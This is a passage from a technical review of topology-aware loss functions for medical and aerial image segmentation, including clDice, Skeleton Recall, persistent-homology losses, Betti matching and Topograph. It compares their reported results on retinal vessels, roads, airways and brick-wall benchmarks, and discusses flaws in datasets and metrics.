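|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton Recall, nnU-Net | Components | 57.0 | 38.8 | 80.9% | 81.0% |
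| Skeleton Recall, HRNet | Components | 149.3 | 27.3 | 80.3% | 76.1% |
| ContextLoss, highest weight | Components inside the true vessels | 2.78 | 1.38 | 82.2% | 80.6% |
| TRACE, nnU-Net | Components plus loops | 115.9 | 79.3 | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| TMAL | Components | 480.2 | 24.5 | 77.7% | 83.0% |
| TMAL | Loops | 5.2 | 21.0 | 77.7% | 83.0% |

All four methods reduced breaks, but none of the studies measured tortuosity or branching in the resulting masks. How much the medical measurements would improve is therefore unknown.

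When used to train nnU-Net, Skeleton Recall did not reduce overlap. With HRNet, a network designed for ordinary photographs, it removed most of the component error and raised clDice from 77.8% to 84.2%, but lowered Dice by 4 points. This combination would be consistent with vessels drawn too wide, since clDice tolerates errors in width. Kirchhoff and colleagues also tested images of roads, cracks, a nerve canal in the jaw and brain arteries, and Skeleton Recall did not always give the best result. On roads with HRNet, the clDice loss left a smaller component error than Skeleton Recall (8.8 compared with 15.4).

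Schacht and colleagues report that ContextLoss repairs up to 44% more missed connections than other methods. This figure comes from retinal photographs, where the error was 2.475 with clDice and 1.378 with ContextLoss, so strictly speaking 44% fewer errors remained. They removed everything outside the true vessels from the prediction before counting its components, so false bridges between vessels did not affect the count. When they counted components in the whole prediction, as is usual, the error was practically the same for both losses (0.170 and 0.172).

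Schacht and colleagues consider the usual count misleading here because it is computed on small patches, and cutting a thickened vessel at a patch's edge can create false components. Their example images show no obvious false connections in the retina. But they confirm that ContextLoss made vessels slightly too wide, which explains most of the drop in Dice. A researcher who wants to measure vessel width might therefore prefer a mask with more gaps. At a lower weight, ContextLoss gave a slightly higher Dice than clDice but reduced the error inside the true vessels by only 5%.

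TRACE had no such drawback in the published averages. Moon and Jang compared it with six other losses on six datasets, including cracks, roads and vessels in the brain and liver. It had the highest Dice on all six and the lowest topological error on four. clDice had a slightly lower topological error on one of the two sets of brain artery images. On roads, a loss based on persistent homology had a marginally lower topological error, and clDice had a slightly better centerline score. On DRIVE, TRACE had a topological error of 79.3, and the next best loss, a version of clDice with a more accurate soft skeleton, had 82.5. The DRIVE test set contained only 10 images and the errors varied widely between them, so small differences between the losses mean little.

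TRACE also depends on correct labels. Its thinning method preserves every component and loop in the ground-truth mask, including specks and tiny loops that an annotator drew by mistake, so the loss trains the network to reproduce these mistakes.

TMAL produced the largest drop in component error, but it also quadrupled the error in the number of loops. Han and colleagues explain that the new target reconnects broken branches but can also create false loops. In a retinal mask, a false loop can join two separate vessels, so a program following one of them from the optic disc would find two routes to the same place. On photographs of cracks in concrete, both errors were lower with TMAL than with any other method tested.

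The formula may be another source of loops, because it sets the target to 0 in the middle of the widest vessel. A network that matched the target exactly would leave a hole there after thresholding, though an additional Dice loss works against this. These holes are probably not the main cause of the loops, because a version with the weights reversed, highest in the middle of wide vessels, had about the same loop error.

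TMAL's lead over other methods is also hard to judge. The best competitor on DRIVE had a component error of 204, and a network trained with clDice had 513, higher than an ordinary U-Net's. Kirchhoff and colleagues measured only 44.5 for nnU-Net with clDice on images from the same collection. They used different test images and image sizes, but the large gap suggests that the competitors in the TMAL study could have performed better. The comparison in the table is more convincing because only the target changed.

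Centerlines also suit only tube-like structures, since the centerline of a round cell captures little of its shape. The method in *Towards High-Quality Image Segmentation* does not use them. During training, it replaces the output at each vessel pixel with the worst output among the vessel pixels in the surrounding 3 by 3 square, so a single missing pixel can count up to nine times. It treats background pixels the same way, so it also penalises isolated false spots and thin false bridges. When Moon and Jang combined this method with TRACE on DRIVE, the topological error fell from 98.2 to 90.2 and Dice rose from 81.5% to 82.0%.

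## Persistent homology: losses that compare components and loops

Components and loops, unlike centerlines, can describe any kind of shape. But their number cannot serve directly as a loss. For example, if a gap separates two components, the count stays at 2 until the gap closes and then jumps to 1, so it does not indicate beforehand which pixel to change. Persistent homology solves this by recording the thresholds at which each component or loop of an image appears and disappears. These thresholds change smoothly with the network's output. All the experiments below concern segmentation, not reconstruction.

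### One row of road pixels

Suppose a network gives five neighbouring pixels these probabilities of being road:

```
0.9   0.9   0.4   0.9   0.9
```

A program lowers a threshold from 1 to 0 and keeps every pixel at or above it.

| Threshold | Pixels kept | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | None | 0 |
| From 0.9 to just above 0.4 | The left pair and the right pair | 2 |
| 0.4 or lower | All five | 1 |

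Two components appear at 0.9. At 0.4 the middle pixel connects them, and one disappears. By convention the younger one disappears, but these are equally old, so the program picks one. The lost component has a birth threshold of 0.9 and a death threshold of 0.4, and the difference, 0.5, is its persistence. If the middle pixel were 0.89, the persistence would be only 0.01, and the extra component would be negligible.

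The true road has one component, so the extra one should not exist. A loss can remove it by moving its two thresholds towards their midpoint, 0.65. The squared distance is

$$(0.9-0.65)^2+(0.4-0.65)^2=0.125$$

The derivative for the middle pixel is $2(0.4-0.65)=-0.5$, so training raises that pixel and closes the gap. The derivative for the pixel where the extra component appeared is +0.5, so training also lowers a correct road pixel. Developers always add a pixel-wise loss, which works against this side effect.

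The mean squared error over a tile of 256 by 256 pixels has a derivative of $2(0.4-1)/65536$, or about −0.00002, with respect to the middle pixel. This is roughly 27,000 times smaller in magnitude than the derivative of the topological loss. Developers multiply the topological loss by a small weight, but even with a weight of 0.01, its derivative is still about 270 times as large as that of the mean squared error.

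A loop similarly appears when the threshold drops to the value of the ring's weakest pixel, and disappears when it drops to the lowest value inside the ring, filling the hole. If the weakest pixel is 0.3 and the interior is 0.1, the loop has a birth threshold of 0.3 and a death threshold of 0.1.

### The loss of 2019

Hu and colleagues were the first to build a segmentation loss on persistent homology. They plot each component and loop as a point in a persistence diagram, using the thresholds at which it appears (birth) and disappears (death) as coordinates. A true mask contains only zeros and ones, so all its features appear at 1 and disappear at 0, except for one component that never disappears.

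A program then pairs the points of the prediction with those of the true mask, components with components and loops with loops, so that the total squared distance is as small as possible:

$$L_{\mathrm{topo}}=\sum_{p}\Bigl[(b_p-b_{\gamma(p)})^2+(d_p-d_{\gamma(p)})^2\Bigr]$$

Here $b$ and $d$ are the birth and death thresholds, and $\gamma(p)$ is the partner of feature $p$. The loss pushes a surplus feature's birth and death thresholds towards each other, as in the row of pixels. The full loss is cross-entropy plus a weight times $L_{\mathrm{topo}}$. Each feature's thresholds depend on only two pixels, so the topological gradient acts on very few pixels in each training step.

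Hu and colleagues calculated the loss on patches of 65 by 65 pixels, because larger patches took too long and contained so many features that wrong pairings became likely. Small patches rarely contain whole loops, so they drew a frame of structure pixels around each one. A road that crosses the patch then forms loops with the frame, and a break in the road merges two of them. This let them concentrate on loops in both training and testing.

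The table compares their network with DIVE, an older network of similar design trained without the topological loss. The Betti error here covers only loops and is averaged over randomly chosen patches.

| Images | Pixel accuracy, DIVE | Pixel accuracy, topological loss | Betti error, DIVE | Betti error, topological loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tissue (ISBI12) | 96.4% | 96.3% | 3.19 | 0.43 |
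| Brain tissue (ISBI13) | 96.4% | 95.7% | 3.88 | 1.25 |
| Brain tissue (CREMI) | 95.0% | 94.6% | 4.38 | 1.11 |
| Retinal vessels (DRIVE) | 95.5% | 95.2% | 3.28 | 1.08 |
| Cracks in roads | 98.5% | 98.3% | 1.58 | 0.67 |
| Roads in Massachusetts | 97.3% | 97.3% | 3.60 | 1.28 |

The Betti error fell by 57 to 87%, while pixel accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. These results showed that a network can learn from topology, but they are now mainly of historical interest because the networks are old and the Betti error measures the number of loops, not their location.

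### A false loop can win

Hu and colleagues proved that a loss of 0 guarantees that the prediction has the same number of components and loops as the true mask, but they may be in different places. All the loops of a true mask lie at the same point of the persistence diagram, so the pairing cannot distinguish between them. As *Efficient Betti Matching Enables Topology-Aware 3D Segmentation via Persistent Homology* points out, the loss essentially checks only whether the counts match.

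Suppose the true map has one ring road, on the left. The network draws it faintly, with a weakest pixel of 0.3, and draws a false ring on the right with a weakest pixel of 0.8. The pixels inside both rings are 0.1. The loss can match only one of these rings to the true one, and it reduces the persistence of the other.

| Ring paired with the true loop | Cost of this pair | Cost of shrinking the other ring | Total |
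|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ring, on the left | 0.50 | 0.245 | 0.745 |
| False ring, on the right | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The program chooses the cheaper pairing. Training then strengthens the false ring and erases the real one.

Such mistakes are common. Stucki, Paetzold and colleagues (2022) found in *Topologically faithful image segmentation via induced matching of persistence barcodes* that more than 99% of loop pairings were wrong on the CREMI images. An uncertain network produces many faint loops, especially early in training, so there are many possible wrong partners. The loss may still have helped in other tests because it removes surplus features even when it pairs the rest wrongly, and because a small patch limits how far apart paired features can be.

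### Adding location

*Persistent Homology with Improved Locality Information for More Effective Delineation*, from the research group behind the region-separation loss for roads, makes the threshold at which a loop appears depend on the loop's position. It starts from a map of distances to the nearest road and adds a value that increases steadily across the image. Roads have low values on a distance map, so the threshold rises instead of falling. If the added value grows by 0.1 per column, a loop whose right edge is in column 20 appears at a threshold of 2, while one whose right edge is in column 60 appears at 6. This difference in birth thresholds makes the loss larger when loops are paired wrongly.

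This works in only one direction at a time. If values grow from left to right, two loops still look alike when one is directly above the other, so the method picks a new random direction at each training step.

The researchers tested the loss by adding 30 errors, one by one, to the distance maps of two road networks. Each error was either a break or a false connection, so the loss should have risen every time. Instead, it fell in about 40% of cases with ordinary thresholds on distance maps, and in about 20% with the added location values.

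The next table gives results for trained networks. Each cell shows the APLS percentage, which compares shortest routes, followed by the Betti error for loops.

| Images | MSE alone | Pairing as in 2019 | Location-aware thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| City roads (RoadTracer) | 66.3 / 2.99 | 67.3 / 1.32 | 73.8 / 0.89 |
| Roads in Massachusetts | 61.3 / 3.09 | 62.5 / 1.28 | 68.7 / 0.90 |
| Nerve cells, three-dimensional | 80.2 / 2.31 | 83.5 / 1.06 | 86.9 / 0.80 |
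| Mouse brain, three-dimensional | 66.0 / 2.92 | 67.6 / 1.39 | 73.4 / 1.06 |

On the Massachusetts roads, the 2019 pairing method cut the Betti error by more than half but raised APLS by only about one point, probably because many of the added loops were in the wrong places to restore the true routes. The region-separation loss, which does not use persistent homology, had a higher Betti error there than the location-aware loss (1.29) but also a higher APLS (73.4), so a more accurate loop count does not always mean better routes. However, the region-separation loss works only on two-dimensional images, while location-aware thresholds also work in three dimensions. The main drawback of these thresholds is that they are slow, taking half a second per 64-by-64-pixel window.

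Stucki and colleagues developed Betti matching, which treats location more strictly. It combines the prediction and the true mask into a comparison image by taking the higher of the two values at each pixel, and it matches two features only if they become the same feature in that image. In the example with two rings, the faint predicted ring and the true ring both become the left ring of the comparison image, so they match. The false ring on the right also appears there, but it has no corresponding true loop. Training therefore strengthens the left ring and weakens the false one.

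Betti matching also gives a score, the Betti matching error, which counts the unmatched features across both masks. The earlier map that cuts one road in two and omits an isolated one has a Betti error of 0 but a Betti matching error of 2, one for the surplus piece and one for the omitted road.

On six sets of images, including roads, buildings and cells, training with Betti matching lowered this error by 13 to 38% compared with a Dice loss. The 2019 loss did worse than the Dice loss on two of the six. The comparison favours Betti matching because its training minimised this same error. But Betti matching also had the lowest overall Betti error on all six sets, and the Dice score hardly changed on most of them.

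*Topograph* (Lux, Berger and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that a loss can do better than others on the number of structures but worse on their locations. Of the six losses tested on aerial images of buildings, the 2019 loss had the smallest error in the number of components but the largest Betti matching error.

The original Betti matching program was slow and handled only two-dimensional images. In *Topology-Preserving Image Segmentation with Spatial-Aware Persistent Feature Matching*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimated that training with it on the full Massachusetts road collection would take more than 20,000 hours on a desktop computer. Their own method needed less than 45 hours.

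Wen and colleagues keep the 2019 pairing method but multiply each pair's mismatch by the squared distance between the places where the two features appear. This distance is a fraction of the image size, and its square is set to at least 0.05. Suppose the two rings are half an image width apart, so the factor is 0.25 for the false ring and 0.05 for the correct one. If the weakest pixel of the false ring is 0.4, pairing it with the true loop gives a weighted mismatch of 0.25 × 0.37, or 0.093, while the correct pair gives 0.05 × 0.50, or 0.025. The method therefore selects the correct pair, which it would not have done without the distances. But if the weakest pixel is 0.8, as before, the false pair's weighted mismatch is only 0.013, and the method still selects it.

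This agrees with what Wen and colleagues found when they inspected a few examples by hand. Their method made far fewer wrong pairings than the 2019 method, but Betti matching seemed more accurate. On a small set of downscaled road images, training took 1.6 hours with their loss and 101.6 hours with Betti matching. The error in the number of components over whole images was 88.9 with their loss and 61.5 with Betti matching, although their loss did better on images of worms.

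Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in time is partly due to programming, because their method uses a fast C++ library and the Betti matching program was written in Python. The Betti matching error took too long to calculate, so they judged topology only by the number of components and loops, which does not directly measure whether those features are in the right places. A later C++ version of Betti matching is much faster and handles three-dimensional images.

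### Reducing the computation

To find all birth and death thresholds, a program represents an image as cells (points, edges, squares and, in three dimensions, cubes), then sorts and processes them all. A patch of 128 by 128 by 128 voxels has 2.1 million voxels and about 17 million cells. In the worst case, computing time grows with the third power of the number of cells, so doubling each side of a three-dimensional patch could multiply the time by 512. Good programs avoid this worst case, but Betti matching must still process the prediction, the true mask and the comparison image, then track features between them.

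Most developers therefore use small patches, but *Towards High-Quality Image Segmentation* notes that this disregards the topology of the whole image. For example, a ring road 200 pixels across does not fit into a patch of 65 by 65 pixels, so the loss can penalise a break in the road but cannot detect whether the whole ring closes.

Topograph finds structural errors without using persistent homology. It turns the network's output into a mask, lays it over the true mask, and divides the result into connected regions of correct road, correct background, missing road and false road. It then checks which regions touch. A region of missing or false road is harmless if it touches exactly one region of correct road and exactly one of correct background. All other wrong regions are critical, and only these contribute to the loss.

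| Wrong region | Correct regions it touches | Critical? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the middle of a road | Two pieces of road | Yes |
| False spot in a field | Background only | Yes |
| Strip that makes the road too wide | One road, one background | No |
| Missing end of a dead-end street | One road, one background | No |

The loss acts on every pixel of a critical region, so it penalizes the whole gap rather than one or two pixels in it. It also gives a stronger guarantee than Betti matching. If the loss is 0, the prediction, the true mask, their overlap and their combined area all have the same topology, with corresponding features in each.

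On microscope images of blood platelets, calculating the Topograph loss once took 96 milliseconds on average, compared with 328 for Betti matching, 603 for the 2019 loss and 10 for the centerline loss clDice. On road images, Topograph had a Betti matching error of 5.6, slightly lower than the 5.9 for Betti matching itself.

Topograph is faster because it works on a thresholded mask, but the mask doesn't show whether a missing pixel had a probability of 0.49 or 0.01. Lux and colleagues partly compensate by shifting the threshold slightly at random during training, which improved their results. Topograph also works only on two-dimensional images.

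Berger, Fontana and colleagues (2026) made Betti matching itself faster in *Sparse Cubical Complexes for Efficient Topology-Preservation in Image Data*. Most of a medical scan is background that the network already classifies with confidence. Their program therefore keeps a voxel only if it belongs to the true structure or has a predicted probability of at least 0.2, and represents the rest as a few large blocks. Features that appear and disappear above 0.2 keep their exact thresholds, and the other thresholds shift by at most 0.2.

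In CT scans of the airways, the program kept only 1.27% of the voxels and found the thresholds 78 times as fast as with the full image. The smallest speedup was sixfold, on brain tissue where cell boundaries fill much of the volume. Computing the entire loss became up to 100 times as fast. Memory use should also shrink with the number of cells, but Berger and colleagues don't report the memory saved.

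They tested the loss on six segmentation tasks. In the table, "without" means training with only Dice and cross-entropy, and the last column gives the extra training time.

| Structure | Dice without | Dice with | Betti matching error without | Betti matching error with | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airways, 3D | 94.5% | 94.5% | 102 | 18.8 | 15% |
| Boundaries of nerve cells, 3D | 78.5% | 77.9% | 367,300 | 80,000 | 14% |
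| Brain metastases, 3D | 68.5% | 68.9% | 5.87 | 4.16 | 8% |
| Heart muscle, 3D | 83.7% | 83.8% | 3.73 | 2.19 | 5% |
| Retinal vessels, 2D | 91.5% | 91.1% | 64.7 | 40.3 | 40% |
| Heart muscle, 2D | 89.3% | 89.4% | 0.241 | 0.109 | 68% |

The topological error fell by 29 to 82%, and Dice never dropped by more than 0.6 points. On retinal vessels, Topograph did just as well, with an error of 40.1. The low training times come partly from a separate trick that runs the loss on the CPU while the GPU works on other images.

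Leaving out the background did not harm accuracy. On airway patches small enough for full Betti matching, the error was 25.1 with the full method and 20.2 with the sparse version, while the extra training time fell from 88% to 19%. Berger and colleagues suspect that the full method needlessly smooths faint background variations that never appear in the finished mask.

The large improvement on airways is harder to interpret. The Betti matching error fell by 82%, but clDice rose only from 0.900 to 0.906. Berger and colleagues attribute such small changes to clDice's dependence on the size of structures. Another possible reason is that many of the errors removed were tiny specks or holes. The Betti matching error counts a stray speck the same as a severed main airway, as one error.

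Death thresholds can also help repair a finished mask. In the row of five pixels, they identify the 0.4 pixel as the place where the two pieces meet, and a program can raise that pixel's value to join them. Berger and colleagues used this method to reconnect loose airway branches in 53 scans, typically adding only 7 bridging voxels per scan. Together with a lower initial threshold, it increased the length of airway found by 2 to 3 percentage points, while Dice fell by 0.5 to 0.7 points. The program accepts bridges through voxels with a probability as low as 0.001. This is reasonable for airways, which form a single tree, but on a road map it could join streets that don't connect.

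### Correct topology in the wrong place or width

All these losses need a reference with the correct structure, and even expert labels may not have it. Each airway label in the data used by Berger and colleagues is a single tree if voxels that touch only at an edge or corner count as connected. If only shared faces count, as in Betti matching, some labels split into as many as 144 pieces. A network trained on them would learn to break airways, so the researchers first filled in the missing voxels. In the brain scans, a standard method of changing the voxel size would have erased 63 metastases from the labels.

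For learned reconstruction, the reference would be a greyscale image, so developers would first have to decide what counts as structure. Berger and colleagues mention reconstruction only as a possible future use of their method.

Correct topology does not ensure correct position either, even when measured by Betti matching. Suppose the true road runs from north to south and the predicted one from east to west. Both are 100 pixels long and 4 wide, end inside the tile, and cross in the middle. Each forms one component, and both belong to the same component of the comparison image, so the Betti matching error is 0. Topograph's loss is also 0, because each wrong arm touches one piece of correct road and one piece of background. The Dice score is only 0.04. The pixel-wise loss is needed to penalize the wrong position, so the topological losses can only supplement it.

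Another problem is that a line one pixel wide is enough to connect two regions. *Topology-Guaranteed Image Segmentation* (Li, Tai and Liu, 2026) shows a retinal image in which a loss based on persistent homology joined separate vessel pieces with such lines. The mask then had the right number of components, but each line would count as a severe narrowing in a calculation of blood flow. The paper's remedy replaces the value at each decisive pixel with a smoothed maximum or minimum over its neighbourhood. Training then changes the surrounding pixels too, which makes the connection wider. Its width depends on the size of the neighbourhood and the amount of smoothing, which the developer has to choose.

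## Comparisons of topology-aware losses on controlled and corrected data

Researchers who propose a topological loss usually report that it beats existing ones, even though they often test on the same few image collections. *TopoMortar* (Valverde, Koga and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 studies of topology-focused segmentation methods. Most used DRIVE (retinal vessels), CREMI (brain tissue) or the Massachusetts road images. The studies split the images into training and test sets differently, and many did not mention whether they had used data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as rotation).

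Most also reported no more than one training run. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the random seed, so two runs with the same loss produce different networks. One loss can therefore outperform another in a single comparison by chance.

A loss can also outperform others for reasons unrelated to topology. DRIVE has very few training images, so a loss may reduce breaks there because it works well with little data, not because it trains the network to preserve connections. That advantage would disappear on a larger dataset. The comparisons below are meant to separate such effects. They all concern segmentation, not reconstruction.

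### A test set of brick walls

Valverde and colleagues photographed brick walls and labelled the mortar. Mortar forms a connected network with a loop around each brick, so both components and loops matter. The task is also easy, so a better network or longer training is less likely to explain an improvement than it would be for retinal vessels.

They took 195 photographs and cut 420 images of 512 by 512 pixels from them, 50 for training, 20 for validation and 350 for testing. Labelling took about 210 hours. The collection lets researchers introduce one difficulty at a time:

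- **Amount of data:** all 50 training images, or only 10 of them.
- **Quality of labels:** accurate labels, automatic labels based on colour, or noisy labels. To make the noisy ones, the researchers reduced the accurate labels to centerlines, distorted these at random and thickened them again, which imitates hasty drawing.
- **Type of test image:** 50 red brick walls like those in the training set, and 300 "shifted" images with shadows, graffiti, bricks of other colours, a tilted camera, or objects beside or in front of the wall.

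They trained nnU-Net with eight losses, using ten random seeds for each. Two of the losses are not topological. One is the ordinary loss, cross-entropy plus Dice, and the other is the region-wise loss, which weights pixels by their distance from a structure's edge. The other six were the persistent-homology loss of 2019, the region-separation loss for roads, clDice, Skeleton Recall, cbDice (a relative of clDice that also considers width) and the warping loss, which uses distance maps to find pixels that change the topology.

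The table gives the results for 50 training images with accurate labels. The errors are average differences in the number of components or loops per image.

| Loss | Training time (hours) | Components, red walls | Loops, red walls | Components, shifted walls | Loops, shifted walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 197 | 88 |
| Region-wise | 14.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 220 | 88 |
| Persistent homology, 2019 | 49.6 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 193 | 99 |
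| Region separation | 28.8 | 33.7 | 43.4 | 118 | 105 |
| clDice | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 81 | 52 |
| Warping | 152.1 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 204 | 80 |
| Skeleton Recall | 7.1 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 180 | 97 |
| cbDice | 58.3 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 233 | 106 |

On the red walls, seven of the eight losses had the same Dice score, 0.91, although their component errors ranged from 1.2 to 5.7. Someone choosing by Dice would have had no reason to prefer clDice, which had the lowest error. However, clDice needed 16.2 GB of graphics memory, compared with 5.6 GB for the ordinary loss.

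The warping loss took 66 times as long as the ordinary loss and did not achieve a lower component error. The region-separation loss had the second-lowest component error on the shifted walls, but Valverde and colleagues attribute this to masks that spread from the mortar onto the bricks. Such masks can cover stray specks and so reduce their number.

The test used one setting for each loss, mostly taken from the original publications. The slow 2019 and warping losses were used only during the last 30% of training. Better settings might have improved some of the losses that did poorly, including the region-separation loss, which had worked well on roads.

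### Poor labels and cheaper remedies

The next table gives component errors on the red walls under different training conditions. The last three rows add simple techniques unrelated to topology.

| Training conditions | Ordinary loss | clDice | Skeleton Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 images, accurate labels | 3.3 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 10 images, accurate labels | 9.6 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| 50 images, automatic labels | 12.3 | 1.8 | 10.4 |
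| 50 images, noisy labels | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Accurate labels, random colours | 1.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Automatic labels, self-distillation | 3.8 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Noisy labels, self-distillation | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

clDice improved topology most consistently, while Skeleton Recall did best with noisy labels. With these labels, Skeleton Recall also cut the loop error on the red walls from 5.1 to 1.5, whereas clDice raised it to 6.8. Valverde and colleagues explain that Skeleton Recall rewards the network for covering the labelled mortar, and that the noisy labels contained a thicker and more accurate skeleton than the one clDice computes. Another kind of labelling error could favour another loss.

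Random colours are a form of data augmentation. During training, a program changed the hue of about half the images so that the network could not rely on bricks being red. On the shifted walls, this lowered the component error with the ordinary loss from 197 to 70, below the 81 obtained with clDice and no colour augmentation.

In self-distillation, a network trains for a third of the usual time, relabels the training images, and continues training on the new labels. It then relabels the images and trains once more, so the total number of training steps stays the same. The new labels tend to smooth out random mistakes. With noisy labels, self-distillation reduced the ordinary loss's component error to 2.4, lower than any loss achieved without self-distillation.

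With either technique, the ordinary loss beat most topological losses. But clDice usually improved too and stayed ahead on components, so a developer can combine it with either technique. A developer with limited time should probably try the augmentation first, because it takes almost no extra time and does not depend on the shape of the structure.

*Disconnect to Connect*, with the same lead researcher, describes a data augmentation meant to reduce breaks. It erases short pieces of vessels or cracks from the training images and fills the holes with plausible background, but leaves the labels intact. The network learns that a line can continue where the image does not show it. The augmentation usually reduced the component error across 48 combinations of datasets, networks and losses. It did so in all eight combinations with the 2019 loss and in 14 of 16 with clDice or the warping loss.

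False detections generally did not increase in these tests, although a network trained to assume continuity might also close a real gap.

### Conflicting results on retinal vessels

Valverde and colleagues also compared the losses on two collections of retinal photographs, DRIVE and the much larger FIVES. They used 13 DRIVE images for training and 5 for testing, and 538 FIVES images for training and 200 for testing.

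| Loss | Component error, DRIVE | Dice, DRIVE | Component error, FIVES | Dice, FIVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 172 | 0.72 | 44 | 0.89 |
| Persistent homology, 2019 | 68 | 0.73 | 43 | 0.86 |
| clDice | 61 | 0.73 | 17 | 0.86 |
| Skeleton Recall | 129 | 0.72 | 38 | 0.83 |
| Warping | 116 | 0.73 | 53 | 0.88 |

On DRIVE, clDice reduced the component error by almost two thirds, while the Dice score barely changed. Six losses beat the ordinary loss by a statistically significant margin on DRIVE, but only three did on FIVES, where the warping loss, for example, lost its advantage. Some of the gains on DRIVE therefore probably came from handling scarce data better, although the datasets also differ in other ways, including how annotators labelled them.

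*Towards High-Quality Image Segmentation*, again with the same lead researcher, reports a later test that contradicts the FIVES result. The ordinary loss had a component error of 10.8 on FIVES, while clDice had 36.6. Both studies used nnU-Net, but the later one trained it for more than 20 times as many steps and computed clDice's soft skeleton with 24 rounds of peeling instead of 3.

Longer training may explain why the ordinary loss improved so much, but not why clDice got worse, and the paper does not discuss the reversal. The 2026 study also repeated the brick-wall test with a different network, and clDice still had a lower component error than the ordinary loss (21.4 against 25.1), but the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. The strong 2025 result for clDice thus depends partly on the network and its settings.

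### Whether diagonal neighbours connect

In *Pitfalls of topology-aware image segmentation*, Berger, Lux and colleagues (2024) identified three weaknesses in comparisons of topology-aware losses: the choice of connectivity, faulty reference labels and unsuitable metrics.

The choice of pixel connectivity matters most for vessels that are one pixel wide and run at an angle. A diagonal line of 10 pixels is one component if diagonal neighbours count as connected and 10 components if they do not.

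If the labels contain many such lines, a network that drew every vessel as one smooth band would get a large component error under the second rule. The airway labels described earlier had the same problem in three dimensions.

In CREMI, the labels mark the boundaries between nerve cells, and a corner contact can determine whether the boundary around a cell is closed. Berger and colleagues found that the three weaknesses strongly affect the scores and rankings of segmentation methods. A paper that doesn't state its connectivity rule is therefore hard to compare with others.

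Berger and colleagues also recommend ways to make evaluation fairer. Avoiding the three weaknesses requires at least choosing a connectivity that suits the structure, checking the labels for topological artifacts before using them, and selecting metrics that measure the property of interest. These steps take little effort compared with training a network.

### Faults in popular datasets

A topological artifact is a feature of the labels that does not exist in the scene, such as a stray pixel or a pinhole. It has almost no effect on Dice, but a component or loop count gives it the same weight as a real vessel or cell.

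CREMI has many artifacts of this kind. The original data label whole nerve cells, so each research group has to derive the boundaries between them, usually by thresholding each pixel's distance from the cells' edges. Valverde and colleagues found that raising the threshold from 3 to 4 made the labelled boundaries 33% larger and closed many of the small loops. Most studies do not document this step, so two papers that report a loop error on CREMI may have used different ground-truth boundaries.

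The Massachusetts road collection has a fault in the images instead. Large white patches cover parts of the aerial photographs, but the labels still show the roads underneath. Valverde and colleagues found that 320 of the 1,108 training images had more than 10% pure white pixels. A network trained on them has to predict roads where the image contains no information. Few researchers have reported whether they removed these images, which adds some uncertainty to the Massachusetts results described earlier.

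The labels in CrackTree, a set of crack photographs, are lines one pixel wide, much thinner than the cracks. Training with Skeleton Recall instead of the ordinary loss reduced the component error from 84 to 14 but also lowered Dice from 0.78 to 0.32. Valverde and colleagues judged that the thick lines drawn by the network trained with Skeleton Recall matched the real cracks better than the labels did. If they are right, Dice was low mostly because the labels are too thin.

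In *Disconnect to Connect*, the training labels for a narwhal tusk were made with a partly automatic method that left thousands of tubules broken. The researchers made the test labels separately and more carefully, so they could check whether a network had learned the true connections or only copied the faulty labels. They could not have checked this if the test labels had contained the same faults.

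### Errors that cancel in a count

Even with perfect labels, a count can hide errors. Suppose a true map has ten separate roads.

| Predicted map | Components | Component error |
|---|---|---|
| One road has a gap | 11 | 1 |
| Five roads have a gap and the other five are missing | 10 | 0 |
| Five roads have a gap, and five false links join separate pieces | 10 | 0 |
| All ten roads are correct, but there are three stray specks | 13 | 3 |

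The only map with ten usable roads gets the worst score, while two badly damaged maps get perfect scores. A developer can also lower the component error without repairing the map. Most programs delete components below a minimum size, and the developer can adjust that size until the count matches, even if the deleted pieces were real roads.

Something similar happened by accident on CREMI. Data augmentation raised the ordinary loss's loop error from 1,356 to 2,371, although it improved Dice from 0.75 to 0.81. Valverde and colleagues found that the networks trained without augmentation left more false holes in the cell boundaries. The labels also contain many small holes, so the false ones brought the total closer to the number in the labels.

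For example, suppose the labels contain 500 loops around real cells and 2,500 pinholes. A network that finds exactly the 500 real cells has a loop error of 2,500. If it also makes 2,500 false holes in random places, its loop error falls to 0.

A nearly useless mask can also have a low loop error. When Valverde and colleagues switched from accurate to noisy training labels, the ordinary loss's loop error on the shifted walls fell from 88 to 19, but Dice also fell, from 0.65 to 0.33. The loop error probably fell because the masks contained few loops of any kind. An empty mask has a loop error equal to the number of true loops, so it can score better than a mask that finds most bricks but adds many false holes.

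Counting in small windows prevents distant errors from cancelling each other out. On the brick walls, errors counted in 128 by 128 pixel windows had a correlation above 0.98 with whole-image errors, so distant cancellations probably did not determine the ranking there. Errors within the same window can still cancel, but the Betti matching error avoids most of this problem.

Weak metrics persist partly out of habit. Reinke and colleagues asked the organisers of 138 image-analysis competitions, held between 2018 and 2022, why they had chosen their metrics. The organisers of 24% of the competitions cited common practice.

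They also give an example that involves both segmentation and reconstruction. The task was to find a protein in one part of the cell nucleus. When researchers treated it as image reconstruction and measured the correlation between pixel values, the prediction scored misleadingly well. Segmentation metrics showed that it was poor.

### Nerve fibres in monkey brains

In *Topology-Aware Training and Spatial Diagnostics for Fiber Bundle Segmentation in Tracer Histology*, Romero Avila, Bintsi and colleagues (2026) compared four losses that none of them had developed. Their images show thin slices of macaque brain in which a tracer makes bundles of nerve fibres visible. A bundle counts as detected if the predicted mask overlaps it at all, and a predicted region counts as false only if it touches no bundle.

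| Loss | Dice | Bundles detected | False regions per slice | Component error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.599 | 88% | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| With clDice | 0.036 | 100% | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| With Betti matching | 0.399 | 85% | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| With Topograph | 0.582 | 85% | 1.6 | 3.3 |

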